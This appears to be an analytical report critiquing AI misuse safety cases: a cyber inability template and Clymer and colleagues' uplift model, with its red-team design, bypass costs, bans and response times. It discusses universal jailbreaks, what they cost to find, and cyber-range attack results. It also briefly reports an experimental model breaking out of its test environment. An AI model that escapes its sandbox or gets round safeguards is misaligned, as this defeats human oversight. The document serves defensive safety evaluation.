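Skilled attackers may also get more out of the same model. The template allows testers to make a limited effort when they represent unsophisticated attackers, but representing stronger ones may require them to add tools and train the model further. A poor result from the limited effort can't show what an expert would achieve with those tools and that extra training.

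The evidence on who gains most from AI is mixed. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a three-day competition in which the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. Experienced teams gained a lot, while less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes. Hack The Box suggests that entry-level users may lack the knowledge to check an AI's output or direct its work. However, the advantage in solving challenges was greatest at medium difficulty and smaller among the top 5 percent of teams. Elite teams with AI still finished three to four times faster.

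In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, novices seemed to gain more than technical participants. On the easiest chain of attack, AI access raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues call this limited evidence, but their trial assigned AI access at random, so it is a better guide than a competition whose AI teams may have differed from the others in many ways. The result still doesn't justify the rule, because experts could gain something valuable on a hard chain even if novices gain more on average on an easy one.

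A developer who relies on the easiest-scenario rule should therefore add a test with skilled participants and measure the time they save as well as the tasks they solve. The added test matters less when agents do nearly all the work, because the user's skill then makes less difference. But agents that capable may also fail the safety test in the easiest scenario.

### A simulated attack on a company network

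Capture-the-flag exercises mostly test one skill at a time. AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to work its way through. A complete attack on "The Last Ones", a range built to resemble a corporate network, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take human experts 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network.

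By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely. Three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, so chance alone could explain the rise from three to six. The newer version also solved the previously unsolved range, which makes real improvement more likely.

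AISI notes that neither range had people or tools to respond to an intrusion, and that the model wasn't penalized for setting off alerts. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once given access, but AISI can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

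Neither AISI report gives a price per attempt, but AISI has published costs for other cyber tests. Those tests allowed up to 50 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per run, and the runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The network attack had a limit of 100 million tokens, so at the same prices an attempt would cost about $20 on average and at most $120. These are rough guesses, because Mythos Preview may cost considerably more per token.

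The conclusion about the $1,000 budget would hold even if these figures were far off. At $200 per attempt, the attacker could afford five attempts. If each had a 30 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 83 percent. This calculation assumes independent attempts against an undefended network. In a real company, the first failure might alert someone and spoil the other four attempts.

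AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. A tenfold increase in budget is a little over three doublings. The template's attacker budgets jump from $1,000 to $1 million, about ten doublings, with no attacker in between for a tester to represent. The trend can't continue indefinitely, since a success rate can't exceed 100 percent, but Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million-token limit.

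### A time limit when the model does the work

Twenty hours is half a working week, which fits within the several days RAND allows an OC1 attacker and easily within the template's several weeks, so the time limit never ruled out this attack. The technical non-expert couldn't complete it because they lacked the skill, and the model now supplies much of that.

A three-week limit restricts how much an attacker can do when people do all the work, but an AI agent can work while the attacker sleeps, and ten copies can run at once. Running ten agents for a day takes one calendar day, ten days of machine time and perhaps an hour of the attacker's attention. A developer who limits the attacker to "several weeks" has to specify which of these the limit covers.

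Calendar time still matters because defenders fix weaknesses and discover intruders. The attacker's budget largely determines how much machine time they get. Limited attention may constrain an attacker who wants to run many operations, but it hardly restricts one who needs to give only a few instructions. A requirement for a model that can work as an agent should therefore state the number of weeks, how much computation the attacker can buy, and how many attempts they can make before the target reacts.

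When attackers work faster, a safeguard also has to delay them longer to stop an attack. The hypothetical attacker had 16 weeks and needed 12 of them with an unguarded model, so a delay of just over four weeks was enough. If an agent cuts the 12 weeks to two, the delay has to be more than 14 weeks. As the working time approaches zero, the required delay approaches the full 16 weeks, and the attacker has time for a bypass that would previously have taken too long.

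A pass mark in human hours also goes out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, if a model handles tasks a quarter as long as the developer's danger line, its successors would reach the line in a little over nine months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction and that it has only six tasks of eight hours or more, but a developer who relies on a safety margin should still expect to recheck it within months.

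### Whether the strongest models can still use the argument

AISI names its capture-the-flag levels after the template's skill levels, from technical non-expert to expert. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of them. A non-expert who gives such tasks to the model performs far above the level of an apprentice, and the template requires the developer to rule out that outcome.

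A developer could fairly object that these levels grade the difficulty of tasks without showing how human experts score on them, or that isolated exercises are poor stand-ins for an attack on a power grid. But the template itself relies on capture-the-flag exercises, so a developer who rejects them after a bad result has no test left to support the inability claim.

A developer could still make the narrower claim that its model can't attack well-defended systems, but it would need to demonstrate this rather than rely on AISI's uncertainty about defended networks. Tests with defenders are beginning to appear. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that AI agents succeeded in 41 to 100 percent of attacks across a set of undefended ranges, and proposes adding AI agents that monitor the network and respond to intrusions. Such a range could stay difficult for longer because the defenders improve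 along with the attackers. Sperisen and colleagues also want active defenders in future tests, but warn that the results will depend on the defenders' skill.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, so the $1,000 attacker may have no way to use it. But restricted access is a safeguard, and a developer who relies on it is no longer arguing that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. When AISI introduced the template, it considered that argument good enough for models with low capabilities. It said that confidence should fall as test results approach the level considered dangerous, and it expected developers of more capable models to argue from safeguards as well.

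In the template, a model can provide uplift without completing an attack alone. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models and found only one that could carry out an entire intrusion, but it warns that many of the others can already find weaknesses, exploit them and gain access. If one of these models handles the stages that a non-expert can't and leaves the easy ones to the person, the non-expert may perform like an apprentice, and the model's developer would need safeguards too.

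## A misuse safety case built on a novice with $30,000

In May 2025 Clymer and colleagues published a safety case for a hypothetical developer whose tests have shown that its model is dangerous without safeguards. The developer offers the model only as an online assistant and keeps the weights private. It argues that the safeguarded model adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm, which it could measure in deaths per year or in money. It sets that amount by translating the risk levels in its safety policy into numbers and aiming for the level it would accept from a weaker model without safeguards.

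### An attempt of at least two weeks

The attacker is a "novice", an individual with little or no experience relevant to the harm and less than $30,000 to spend. In a misuse attempt, a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one route. An attempt may last a month or three years, whereas the $1,000 attacker in the cyberattack template had at most several weeks. The developer asks experts to estimate how common each length is.

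The two-week minimum depends on the assumption that no novice can succeed along this route any faster, so shorter attempts add nothing to the estimated risk. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the assumptions behind their estimate are false, but they think a developer can make all of them cautious. Two weeks looks cautious for laboratory work that takes months. They present their argument as suitable for any kind of harm, but several lines of their evidence concern pathogen development, and a two-week minimum suits that much better than cyberattacks. The AI agents in RAND's second study solved each practice challenge in under an hour. If a developer used the same minimum in a cyber safety case, an attack that took three days wouldn't count. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harm as an open problem, because a developer probably couldn't repair its safeguards before the attacker finished.

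Harm that needs only a few requests is a problem for a different reason. The safety case relies on delay, which builds up over many requests. If getting past the safeguards takes three hours per answer, an attacker who needs 200 answers loses 600 hours, or 15 working weeks, while one who needs two loses six hours. Account bans also work best against repeat users. In the paper's example, the developer suspends users who repeatedly make suspicious requests and bans them if they continue, so someone who needs two answers may have both before the first suspension.

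The definition also excludes two novices who work together, anyone with relevant training and anyone with $30,000 or more. No red-team result in the safety case covers these people. The developer has to show separately that their use of the model doesn't add serious risk.

### The claims and the evidence for them

Three claims support the conclusion: the model can add serious risk only along the chosen route, the safeguards and the developer's policies keep the risk on that route below the limit, and the safeguards stay in place. Clymer and colleagues divide the second claim into smaller ones and list the evidence a developer could offer for each.

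| Claim | Evidence offered |
|---|---|
| The model can push risk above the limit only along the chosen route | Experts' assessment of the results of dangerous-capability tests |
| The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within one month | The developer's own policy |
| The test requests represent what attackers would ask | Experts' assessment |
| The tested safeguards are no stronger than the ones in use | A comparison of the two, and experts' assessment of how many answers a day help a novice |
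| Red-team members are on average more competent than novices, have comparable resources and want to succeed | Hiring criteria, pay, access to resources and the absence of conflicting interests |
| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Arguments that rare misbehaviour, poisoned training data and deception by the model are unlikely |
| The time added for account bans is a cautious estimate | Results from a separate red team, and experts' adjustment for illegal methods |
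| The risk calculation is cautious, including for a sudden collapse of the safeguards | Experts' assessment |
| The safeguards will stay in place | The developer's own policy, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be willing and able to remove them |

Once all of this is in place, the estimated risk for the coming month must also be below the limit.

A developer could check some of this evidence from its own records, such as whom it hired for the red team and how it paid them. Other entries are promises, which a reader can judge only by the developer's past conduct.

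The judgement about outsiders needs more support. RAND judged some attacks on a company's model weights feasible even for amateurs, and a thief who published the weights would give every novice access to a copy without safeguards.

The evidence about the model's behaviour may also be out of date. Clymer and colleagues dismiss rare misbehaviour partly because their assistant can't cause large-scale harm on its own. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a post by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, mentions a developer's disclosure that an experimental model had broken out of its isolated test environment. That is well short of large-scale harm, but a developer making the same argument today would need current tests to support it.

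### What rests on expert judgement alone

The paper supports its test requests and risk calculation only with expert assessment. The claim about the chosen route has slightly more support, because the experts have test results to look at. But a test can cover only the routes that somebody thought of, and the experts are still giving an opinion when they conclude from the scores that only this route matters.

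An error here would undermine the whole safety case, because the red team and the risk calculation cover only one route. A developer might set a limit of $10 million in expected damage a year and correctly find in its evaluation that the chosen route adds $6 million. If two routes that the experts dismissed add $3 million each, the total is $12 million, which is over the limit. Even perfect red-teaming of the chosen route would not reveal the mistake.

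The paper also words this claim in two ways. In the summary, the model can pose the risk only by helping novices along the chosen route. The full safety case limits the route but doesn't mention novices. A developer using the full version could support its claim without checking whether the model also helps a trained person along the same route. Such a person might need fewer answers and so lose less time to the safeguards. The summary's stronger claim isn't safe to assume either, because the nine risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* show no uniform pattern of AI helping weak attackers more than strong ones.

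When there are many routes to a kind of harm, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing one that is especially easy to get help with or especially close to innocent work. If users can't get past the safeguards there, they probably can't on the other routes. This resembles the easiest-scenario rule in the cyberattack template, except that "easiest" now describes bypassing the safeguards rather than carrying out the attack. Developers would have fewer routes to test, but somebody would still have to show that the chosen one is the easiest. Clymer and colleagues ask for experimental evidence of this or, again, expert judgement.

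Clymer and colleagues set no minimum number of experts and no rule for handling disagreements among them. They describe their risk calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and they advise caution when a conclusion depends heavily on the model's details. A developer could take that advice further by publishing the range of the experts' answers, so that readers would know if, for example, one expert in five thought a second route mattered.

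### A red team in place of the novice

To make the red team more skilled than the novice, Clymer and colleagues would recruit two groups. Contractors would receive a flat wage and a bonus that grows with the risk their results imply. Members of the public could join a competition that pays only for requests they get the model to answer. Contractors shouldn't own shares in the developer, because they would profit from a release that their success could block. The developer would also drop contractors who do much worse than the rest, since bored testers stop looking for new bypasses.

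The team gets at least the resources a novice would have, including other AI models, a cash budget and access to black markets. It also needs at least as much information about the safeguards. If a developer plans to publish a description of its filters on release day, the team should have that description beforehand.

Specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the route, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. The developer hides this set from the people who build the safeguards, who might otherwise tune their filters to the test. Some requests are too dangerous to show testers, so the developer may replace them with safer ones if it can demonstrate that the safeguards refuse the replacements just as thoroughly.

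Testers then try to get answers, in any order. Each answer receives a score from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer).

The developer records how long each answer took to get, because an average would hide large differences. Suppose a tester finds nothing for 20 hours and then gets 30 answers in the next two. The average is 44 minutes per answer, but the first took more than 20 hours and the others about four minutes each. This pattern suggests a general bypass, which the paper calls a "universal jailbreak". It makes the model respond to any question as it would without safeguards. Using it takes almost no skill, and a novice who copied it from the tester would skip the 20 hours.

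Several rules deliberately favour the testers. Testers can start with the easiest requests, while a real attacker needs particular answers. They can also submit an answer for scoring every five minutes without a penalty for wrong ones, whereas a novice who acted on a wrong answer might lose weeks. Clymer and colleagues consider a penalty more realistic, but it works only if testers don't already know the correct answers, and testers who repeat the exercise will learn them.

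### Bans and updates counted as lost time

The assistant in the paper requires users to prove their identity, which makes it harder for a banned user to open a new account. Banning the testers would show how well this works, but it would also give them less time to look for bypasses and make the results more erratic. In the main test, the developer therefore only tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their record. The added time makes their result worse, so they still have a reason to avoid bans.

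A separate red team measures how long it takes to regain access after a ban. Suppose a tester works for 30 hours and triggers four bans, and the separate team needs 20 hours to get a new account. The tester's recorded time becomes 110 hours. If an attacker willing to break the law could return in two hours, the figure should be 38 hours. The developer can't ask its testers to commit crimes, so experts have to adjust for illegal methods, which in this example reduces the estimated delay by a factor of nearly three.

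The developer also updates the model and its filters every 24 hours to block newly discovered bypasses. A tester with a general bypass could get answers to the whole set of requests before the first update. To prevent this, the developer updates the safeguards during the test after every three answers or 24 hours, whichever comes first. It chooses three because experts judge that a novice can't benefit from more than three answers in a day.

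That number seems plausible for someone who asks a question, spends the rest of the day in a laboratory and comes back with another. If a novice could use 30 answers a day, a bypass that survived until the next update would yield ten times as many useful answers as the test assumes. The number is also hard to apply to an AI agent, because a single instruction can start hours of work. Clymer and colleagues wrote about an assistant that answers questions, so the developer of an agent would need a different measure, such as how much of the attack the agent can complete between updates.

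### Bypasses that a novice can copy or buy

A red team may be far more skilled than the average novice and still miss a bypass that somebody finds after release, because many more people are looking by then. If each of 20 testers has a 5 percent chance of finding a particular bypass and they search independently, there is a 36 percent chance that none of them finds it. If 10,000 users each have a 0.1 percent chance, at least one of them will almost certainly find it. Most of these users don't want to hurt anyone, but some will post what they find.

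Other people may sell a bypass to novices. The developer in the paper pays people to report bypasses, and buys them on black markets when the price falls below what a novice might conceivably spend. The $30,000 budget matters most here. The paper's equations count only time, so the budget affects the estimate through what novices could buy and what the developer lets its red team buy.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues for FAR.AI, 2026) puts the average cost of finding a general bypass at about $58 for one model and $278 for another, both under 1 percent of the novice's budget. It reports no general bypass for two other models. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, expert testers tried to get past the biological-misuse safeguards of two models released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes for one and more than seven hours for the other.

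Even seven hours is short compared with an attempt that lasts more than two weeks. A novice would need much longer to find the same bypass but could copy a published one in minutes. A developer whose model had such a weakness would have to show that bans and daily updates added enough delay to make up for it. If they didn't, its own policy would forbid the release.

### One month to respond

People may share or sell new bypasses after release, so Clymer and colleagues have the developer keep testing throughout the deployment, with a red team that may search for months. If the estimated risk is heading above the limit, the developer has one month to bring it down by strengthening the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the model.

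The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also says that safeguards need continual testing, and it attributes the shortage of realistic data on them partly to the speed at which developers build and release models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI think that paying people who report bypasses could help keep safeguards effective after release.

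Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the one-month figure is arbitrary. To check whether it is short enough, they simulate a deployment in which a general bypass suddenly appears and the developer can't block it. With their example inputs, risk takes three months to reach the limit. A developer who needs one month to respond would therefore have up to two months to notice the problem.

The delay exists because attempts are slow. People who were already trying make faster progress, but they don't all succeed at once, and newcomers still have weeks or months of work ahead. With a faster kind of attack, the three months would shrink, and a month might be far too long. The simulation also assumes that the bypass doesn't change how many people try or when they start. News of a working bypass could attract people who would otherwise never have tried, which would leave the developer less time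 than in the simulation.

An attempt can still succeed even if the developer responds within a month. A novice who starts on the day the bypass appears and needs three weeks will finish before the developer's deadline. The safety case allows for this because it limits expected harm, and few novices are likely to start in any one month. If there are twelve attempts a year, spread evenly, about one begins during the response period. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage one success would do and how likely an attempt is to succeed with the unguarded model.

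The paper is also inconsistent about when the month begins. In the summary, it starts when the developer sees risk rising towards the limit, but in the full safety case it starts when the developer identifies risk above the limit. With the later start, the model could exceed the limit for weeks while the developer kept to its policy. The earlier start is better, and it matches the paper's requirement that the developer forecast risk a month ahead.

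The developer would lose money and customers by restricting access to a popular product, and its only evidence that it would restrict access on time is its own policy. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers practise their response in drills before release. A developer that had timed several drills could replace the arbitrary month with a measured figure, although drills can't show whether managers would accept the lost revenue in a real case.

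## Calculating the risk that remains from the novice

A red team measures its result in hours, while the developer sets its limit on risk in deaths or money. Clymer and colleagues convert one to the other with an "uplift model", a set of four equations that the AI Security Institute presents as the paper's key contribution. The model subtracts the time an attacker loses to the safeguards from the time left for the attack.

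### The symbols and the equations

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Experts on the threat |
| D | Expected damage per successful attempt | Experts on the threat |
| f(t) | Share of attempts that last for a time t | Experts on the threat |
| p_none(t) | Chance that an attempt of length t succeeds with no AI assistant | Experts on the threat |
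| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an unguarded assistant | Experts, using tests of dangerous capabilities |
| Q | Harmful requests a novice makes per week to an unguarded assistant | Experts, using the same tests |
| E(r) | Total time lost to safeguards in getting r answers | Red team |
| p_post(t) | Chance of success with the safeguarded assistant | Calculated |

To find the risk in any of the three situations, the developer takes each possible length of attempt and multiplies the share of attempts that last that long by their chance of success. It adds up the results and multiplies the total by the number of attempts and the damage per success:

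> R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral sign stands for the adding up. Uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with none:

> U = R(safeguarded) − R(none)

The red team's result enters through the last equation:

> p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r/Q is the time a novice takes to make r requests to an unguarded assistant, and E(r) is the extra time the safeguards add. Suppose a novice can make 15 requests a week without safeguards, so 30 requests take two weeks. If getting past the safeguards adds 2 hours and 40 minutes per answer, 30 answers take an extra 80 hours, or two more working weeks. After four weeks, this novice has the same chance of success as someone who has used an unguarded assistant for two weeks.

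Equation 2 in the paper, which gives the risk with no assistant, must contain a misprint. It uses p_pre, the curve for the unguarded assistant, although Clymer and colleagues define p_none for this case and don't use it in any other equation. A developer who followed the printed version would subtract the risk of an unguarded assistant from the risk of a safeguarded one, so the result could never be above zero and every model would pass.

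### An example with three lengths of attempt

In this invented example, attempts last 4, 12 or 40 weeks, and the safeguards double the time a novice needs. The values in the safeguarded column are therefore the same as those for an unguarded assistant after 2, 6 and 20 weeks.

| Length of attempt | Share of attempts | Success with no model | Success with unguarded model | Success with safeguarded model |
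|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 60% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 12 weeks | 30% | 0.5% | 2% | 1% |
| 40 weeks | 10% | 2% | 6% | 3.5% |
| Weighted average | | 0.41% | 1.5% | 0.77% |

The unguarded model adds 1.09 percentage points to the average chance of success and the safeguarded one adds 0.36, so the safeguards remove two thirds of the uplift. The misprinted equation would give minus 0.73 points, which would mean that releasing the model reduced the risk.

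If there are ten attempts a year and each success does $1 billion of damage, the expected damage is $41 million a year with no model, $150 million with the unguarded model and $77 million with the safeguarded one. The safeguards cut the uplift from $109 million to $36 million. These are averages over many years. With the safeguarded model, novices would succeed about once in 13 years, so most years would pass without damage and the developer would learn very little from them about whether its estimate was right.

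Society can also lower the risk without strengthening the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues note that such measures reduce either the damage from each successful attack or the chance that an attack succeeds. If better preparation halved the damage in this example, the remaining uplift would fall to $18 million.

### The few attempts that last longest

Only one attempt in ten lasts 40 weeks, but these attempts contribute 0.35 of the 0.77 percentage points of remaining risk, or about 45 percent. They also account for 42 percent of the remaining uplift. The safeguards are least effective against them, removing 63 percent of the uplift, compared with 75 percent for 4-week attempts. This difference in effectiveness depends on the invented curves and could change with real ones.

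Clymer and colleagues set no upper limit on the length of an attempt, so they would count the longest ones. A developer who borrowed "several weeks" from the cyberattack template, and took that to mean at most 12 weeks, would leave out any that took longer. Its estimate of the uplift would drop from $36 million to $21 million, even though the model, the safeguards and the attackers were the same. If its limit on uplift were $30 million, it would release a model that should have failed.

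Experts need to estimate especially carefully how many novices persist for most of a year, because moving 5 percent of attempts from the 4-week group to the 40-week group would raise the uplift from $36 million to $43 million.

### A bypass that anyone can copy

The calculation so far assumes that every novice loses time to the safeguards. If someone publishes a general bypass that takes minutes to copy, E(r) falls almost to zero and the safeguarded model is no safer than the unguarded one. Average success returns to 1.5 percent and the uplift to $109 million.

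This is a realistic worst case. In its report on trends up to October 2025, AISI said it had found a general bypass for every system it tested, and that the forbidden information obtained this way was about as accurate as the answers of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. It also cautioned that a model's willingness to answer doesn't show whether a novice could use the answer.

Even before a bypass becomes common knowledge, a developer can underestimate the risk by treating all novices alike. Suppose half of novices know where to find a bypass and are not delayed, while the other half never get a useful answer and continue without the model. Their average chance of success is about 0.96 percent, compared with 0.77 percent if everyone's time doubles. Clymer and colleagues allow for such differences by defining E(r) as a random quantity, but the developer still has to calculate the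 risk for each group before averaging.

### Which way the assumptions err

The equations rest on six assumptions. Most of them make the estimate too low when they fail.

The estimate assumes that novices can succeed only if they spend at least two weeks. If this is false, the estimate is too low. In the example, a hundred shorter attempts a year, each with a 0.01 percent chance of success, would add $10 million to the expected damage.

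*The number of attempts per year is fixed, and the attempts are spread evenly over time.* This assumption can make the estimate too high or too low. If the model encourages more people to try and the number of attempts rises from 10 to 15, the uplift rises from $36 million to about $75 million. The AI Security Institute expects more people to try to get past a model's safeguards over the course of a deployment.

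On the other hand, safeguards may discourage people. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight releases, treats safeguards as deterring a share of opportunistic misuse, even when skilled users can remove them. If three of the ten novices give up on the assistant once it refuses them, the uplift is $25 million when they continue without it and $13 million when they abandon the attack. Clymer and colleagues would count all three as patient people who keep looking for a bypass.

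The estimate assumes that each attempt is independent. This matters less for the average than it might seem, because expected damage can be added up even when attempts are linked. The estimate will still be too low if novices learn from each other's failures, and too high if the first success leads to arrests and tighter controls. Links between attempts also make bad years worse, because novices who rely on the same bypass may all succeed in the same year.

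The calculation assumes that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. This probably makes the estimate too low, since the assistant could also help a novice do more damage. If it raised the damage per success by 20 percent, the uplift would rise by more than 40 percent, to about $51 million, because the baseline being subtracted would stay the same. In the nine cyber scenarios of *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contributed to the uplift, and none was the main cause in all nine. Those results are estimates, and for eight of the scenarios they came from language models standing in for experts, so they are only weak evidence about novices.

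The estimate is also too low because it is based on novices making the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. Real attackers can look up whatever the assistant refuses to tell them and save their effort for the answers they can't find elsewhere.

The equations can also give a novice a lower chance of success with a safeguarded model than with no model. If safeguards made everything take ten times as long, a 40-week attempt would get only as far as 4 weeks with an unguarded model, a 0.5 percent chance of success. The same novice has a 2 percent chance with no model, and so would stop using the model. A developer should therefore set p_post no lower than p_none. Otherwise, negative uplift for one group of attackers could cancel out positive uplift for another.

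*The estimate assumes that novices want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.* If they can use more, the estimate is too low. To be cautious, Clymer and colleagues tell the developer to choose the highest number that could be useful at any stage. This is cautious in the red-team test because a higher number lets testers collect more answers before the developer next updates the safeguards.

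In the last equation, however, a higher number has the opposite effect. Suppose novices really make 15 requests a week but the developer enters 30. Two weeks of progress then appears to require 60 answers instead of 30. At 2 hours and 40 minutes per answer, the estimated delay grows from two weeks to four, which makes the novices look slower than they are. A cautious developer would use a high figure in the test and a low one in the equation.

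### No symbol for money

None of the equations include the novice's $30,000 budget, so the calculated chance of success is the same for a novice with $29,000 as for one with $300, unless the experts redraw their curves.

Leaving money out of the calculation can overstate or understate the remaining risk. If a novice pays $5,000 for a bypass that would have taken four weeks to find, the developer should record almost no delay, even though the novice has spent a sixth of the budget. But the calculation also ignores any money the model saves. A novice who no longer has to pay a consultant $5,000 can spend it on equipment, and may succeed more often without working any faster.

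A price is also hard to enter into the equations. FAR.AI's press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of finding a general bypass for two leading models above $14,200, because its search had reached that amount without finding one. A novice who could save $500 a week would need about 28 weeks to save that much. A novice who already has $30,000 could pay for the same search twice with almost no delay. The developer would need to know how many novices are in each position, but the definition doesn't include that information.

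Weaker safeguards on other models also complicate the baseline. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* warns that an attacker refused by one model can move on to another. Clymer and colleagues define the baseline as having no AI assistant. If developers took this to mean only their own assistant, each could argue that novices already succeed about 1.5 percent of the time with a competitor's badly guarded model, and that its own release therefore adds almost no risk.

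### When the safeguards fail overnight

The equations give a steady yearly risk. For their simulation of a sudden failure, Clymer and colleagues work through a deployment day by day.

1. The program draws random starting dates for the attempts.
2. Until a general bypass appears, each attempt follows the curve for the safeguarded model.
3. When the bypass appears, the program finds the point on the unguarded curve with the same chance of success, and the attempt continues from there.
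4. For each day, the program multiplies each attempt's chance of success by the probability that the attempt ends that day. It adds these up and converts the total into damage per year.

In the invented example, a novice who has worked for 12 weeks against safeguards has a 1 percent chance of success, the same as after 6 weeks with an unguarded model. If a bypass appears that day, the novice needs only 6 more weeks, instead of 12, to reach 2 percent.

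In the paper's example, risk crosses the limit three months after the bypass appears and eventually levels off again.

The three-month figure depends heavily on how far below the limit the risk starts. I applied the same steps to the invented example, using straight lines between the known points on the curve. Average success rises from 0.77 percent to about 1.08 percent after 4 weeks and 1.33 percent after 12. If the limit on uplift is $90 million, risk crosses it after 11 or 12 weeks, close to the result in the paper. If the limit is $50 million, risk crosses it after 13 days, so a response that takes a month comes too late.

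The simulation may also underestimate how quickly a novice progresses once the safeguards fail. Clymer and colleagues assume that an attempt's progress depends only on its current chance of success and the model available. But a novice who has been refused for weeks may have a list of unanswered questions and have finished the work that didn't need the model. Once a bypass appears, this person could move faster than someone who reached the same point without obstacles.

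A case from June 2026 gives some idea of how quickly a developer can respond. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company was ordered on 12 June to block foreign nationals from using two of its models. Anthropic understood the reason to be a reported bypass of one of them, Fable 5. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time.

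Anthropic withdrew the models almost at once, but 18 days passed before Fable 5 could return with a repair. In the example with the $50 million limit, withdrawing the model would have been fast enough, but keeping it online during 18 days of repairs would have been too slow. We can't infer from this case that a company would act as fast voluntarily, because the government forced the withdrawal. The bypass also wasn't general. Anthropic said that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor software weaknesses, all already known. The 18 days also don't include the time it took to discover and report the bypass.

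The new filter flagged more legitimate programming requests than the old one. Clymer and colleagues' model doesn't count the harm of blocking legitimate users, so a developer could reach zero uplift in it by blocking everybody. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* does count the harm from safeguards that hinder defenders, and under its equations safeguards can do more harm than good.

### How uncertain the inputs are

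Clymer and colleagues think a toy model with uncertain inputs, like theirs, is generally more helpful than no model. The number of attempts and the damage per success are probably the least certain inputs. For one scenario in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. They disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage than about chances of success. One expert's estimate of a figure with AI's help was a third of the figure without it.

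An error in either of these two inputs causes a proportional error in the result. If experts' estimates of the number of attempts range from 3 to 30 a year, the uplift in the example ranges from $11 million to $108 million, however carefully the red team has measured the delay. A developer can be more confident when it compares two versions of its safeguards, because the number of attempts and the damage are the same for both. In the example, the safeguards remove two thirds of the uplift whether there are 3 attempts a year or 30, but the developer still can't tell whether the remaining third is below its limit.

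## How developers argue about whom a model helps

Clymer and colleagues leave it to the developer to show that attackers other than novices gain too little from the model to matter. Developers usually argue that experts and governments can already do what the model helps with, or can get similar help elsewhere. If so, the added danger comes from people who lack skill, and safeguards that stop low-resource attackers are strong enough.

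### What the argument assumes

Developers seldom write this argument out in full. It needs five premises:

1. Skilled or well-funded attackers already have the knowledge the model offers, or a substitute such as staff, consultants or their own software.
2. The model therefore adds little to their chance of success, the damage they do or the number of attacks they make.
3. Unskilled people fail mainly because they lack knowledge, rather than money, materials or practice, and the model can supply it.
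4. Enough unskilled people would try for their better chances to matter.
5. An attacker without skill also lacks the money to make up for it.

Anthropic used something like the fourth premise in May 2025, when it removed some employees from the list of possible thieves its security had to stop. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the danger at that level came from "large numbers of users" with access to an unguarded model, and the few employees who could steal one hardly affected the risk.

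Developers argue about how much danger a model adds, and the answer depends on how they measure it. Suppose 100 novices a year attempt an attack, and a model raises their chance of success from 0.1 to 1 percent. Four expert groups also try, and the model raises their chance from 20 to 30 percent. The novices become ten times as likely to succeed, and the experts one and a half times as likely. On average, the model adds 0.9 successful attacks a year among novices and 0.4 among experts. If each successful expert attack does five times as much damage as a novice one, the experts account for more than two thirds of the added harm.

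### Experts who save time

An expert who already knows everything the model knows may still finish sooner with its help. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 that the model's information on known weapons was enough to save "even domain experts substantial time". In a planning exercise on a plant disease, two-person teams took 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

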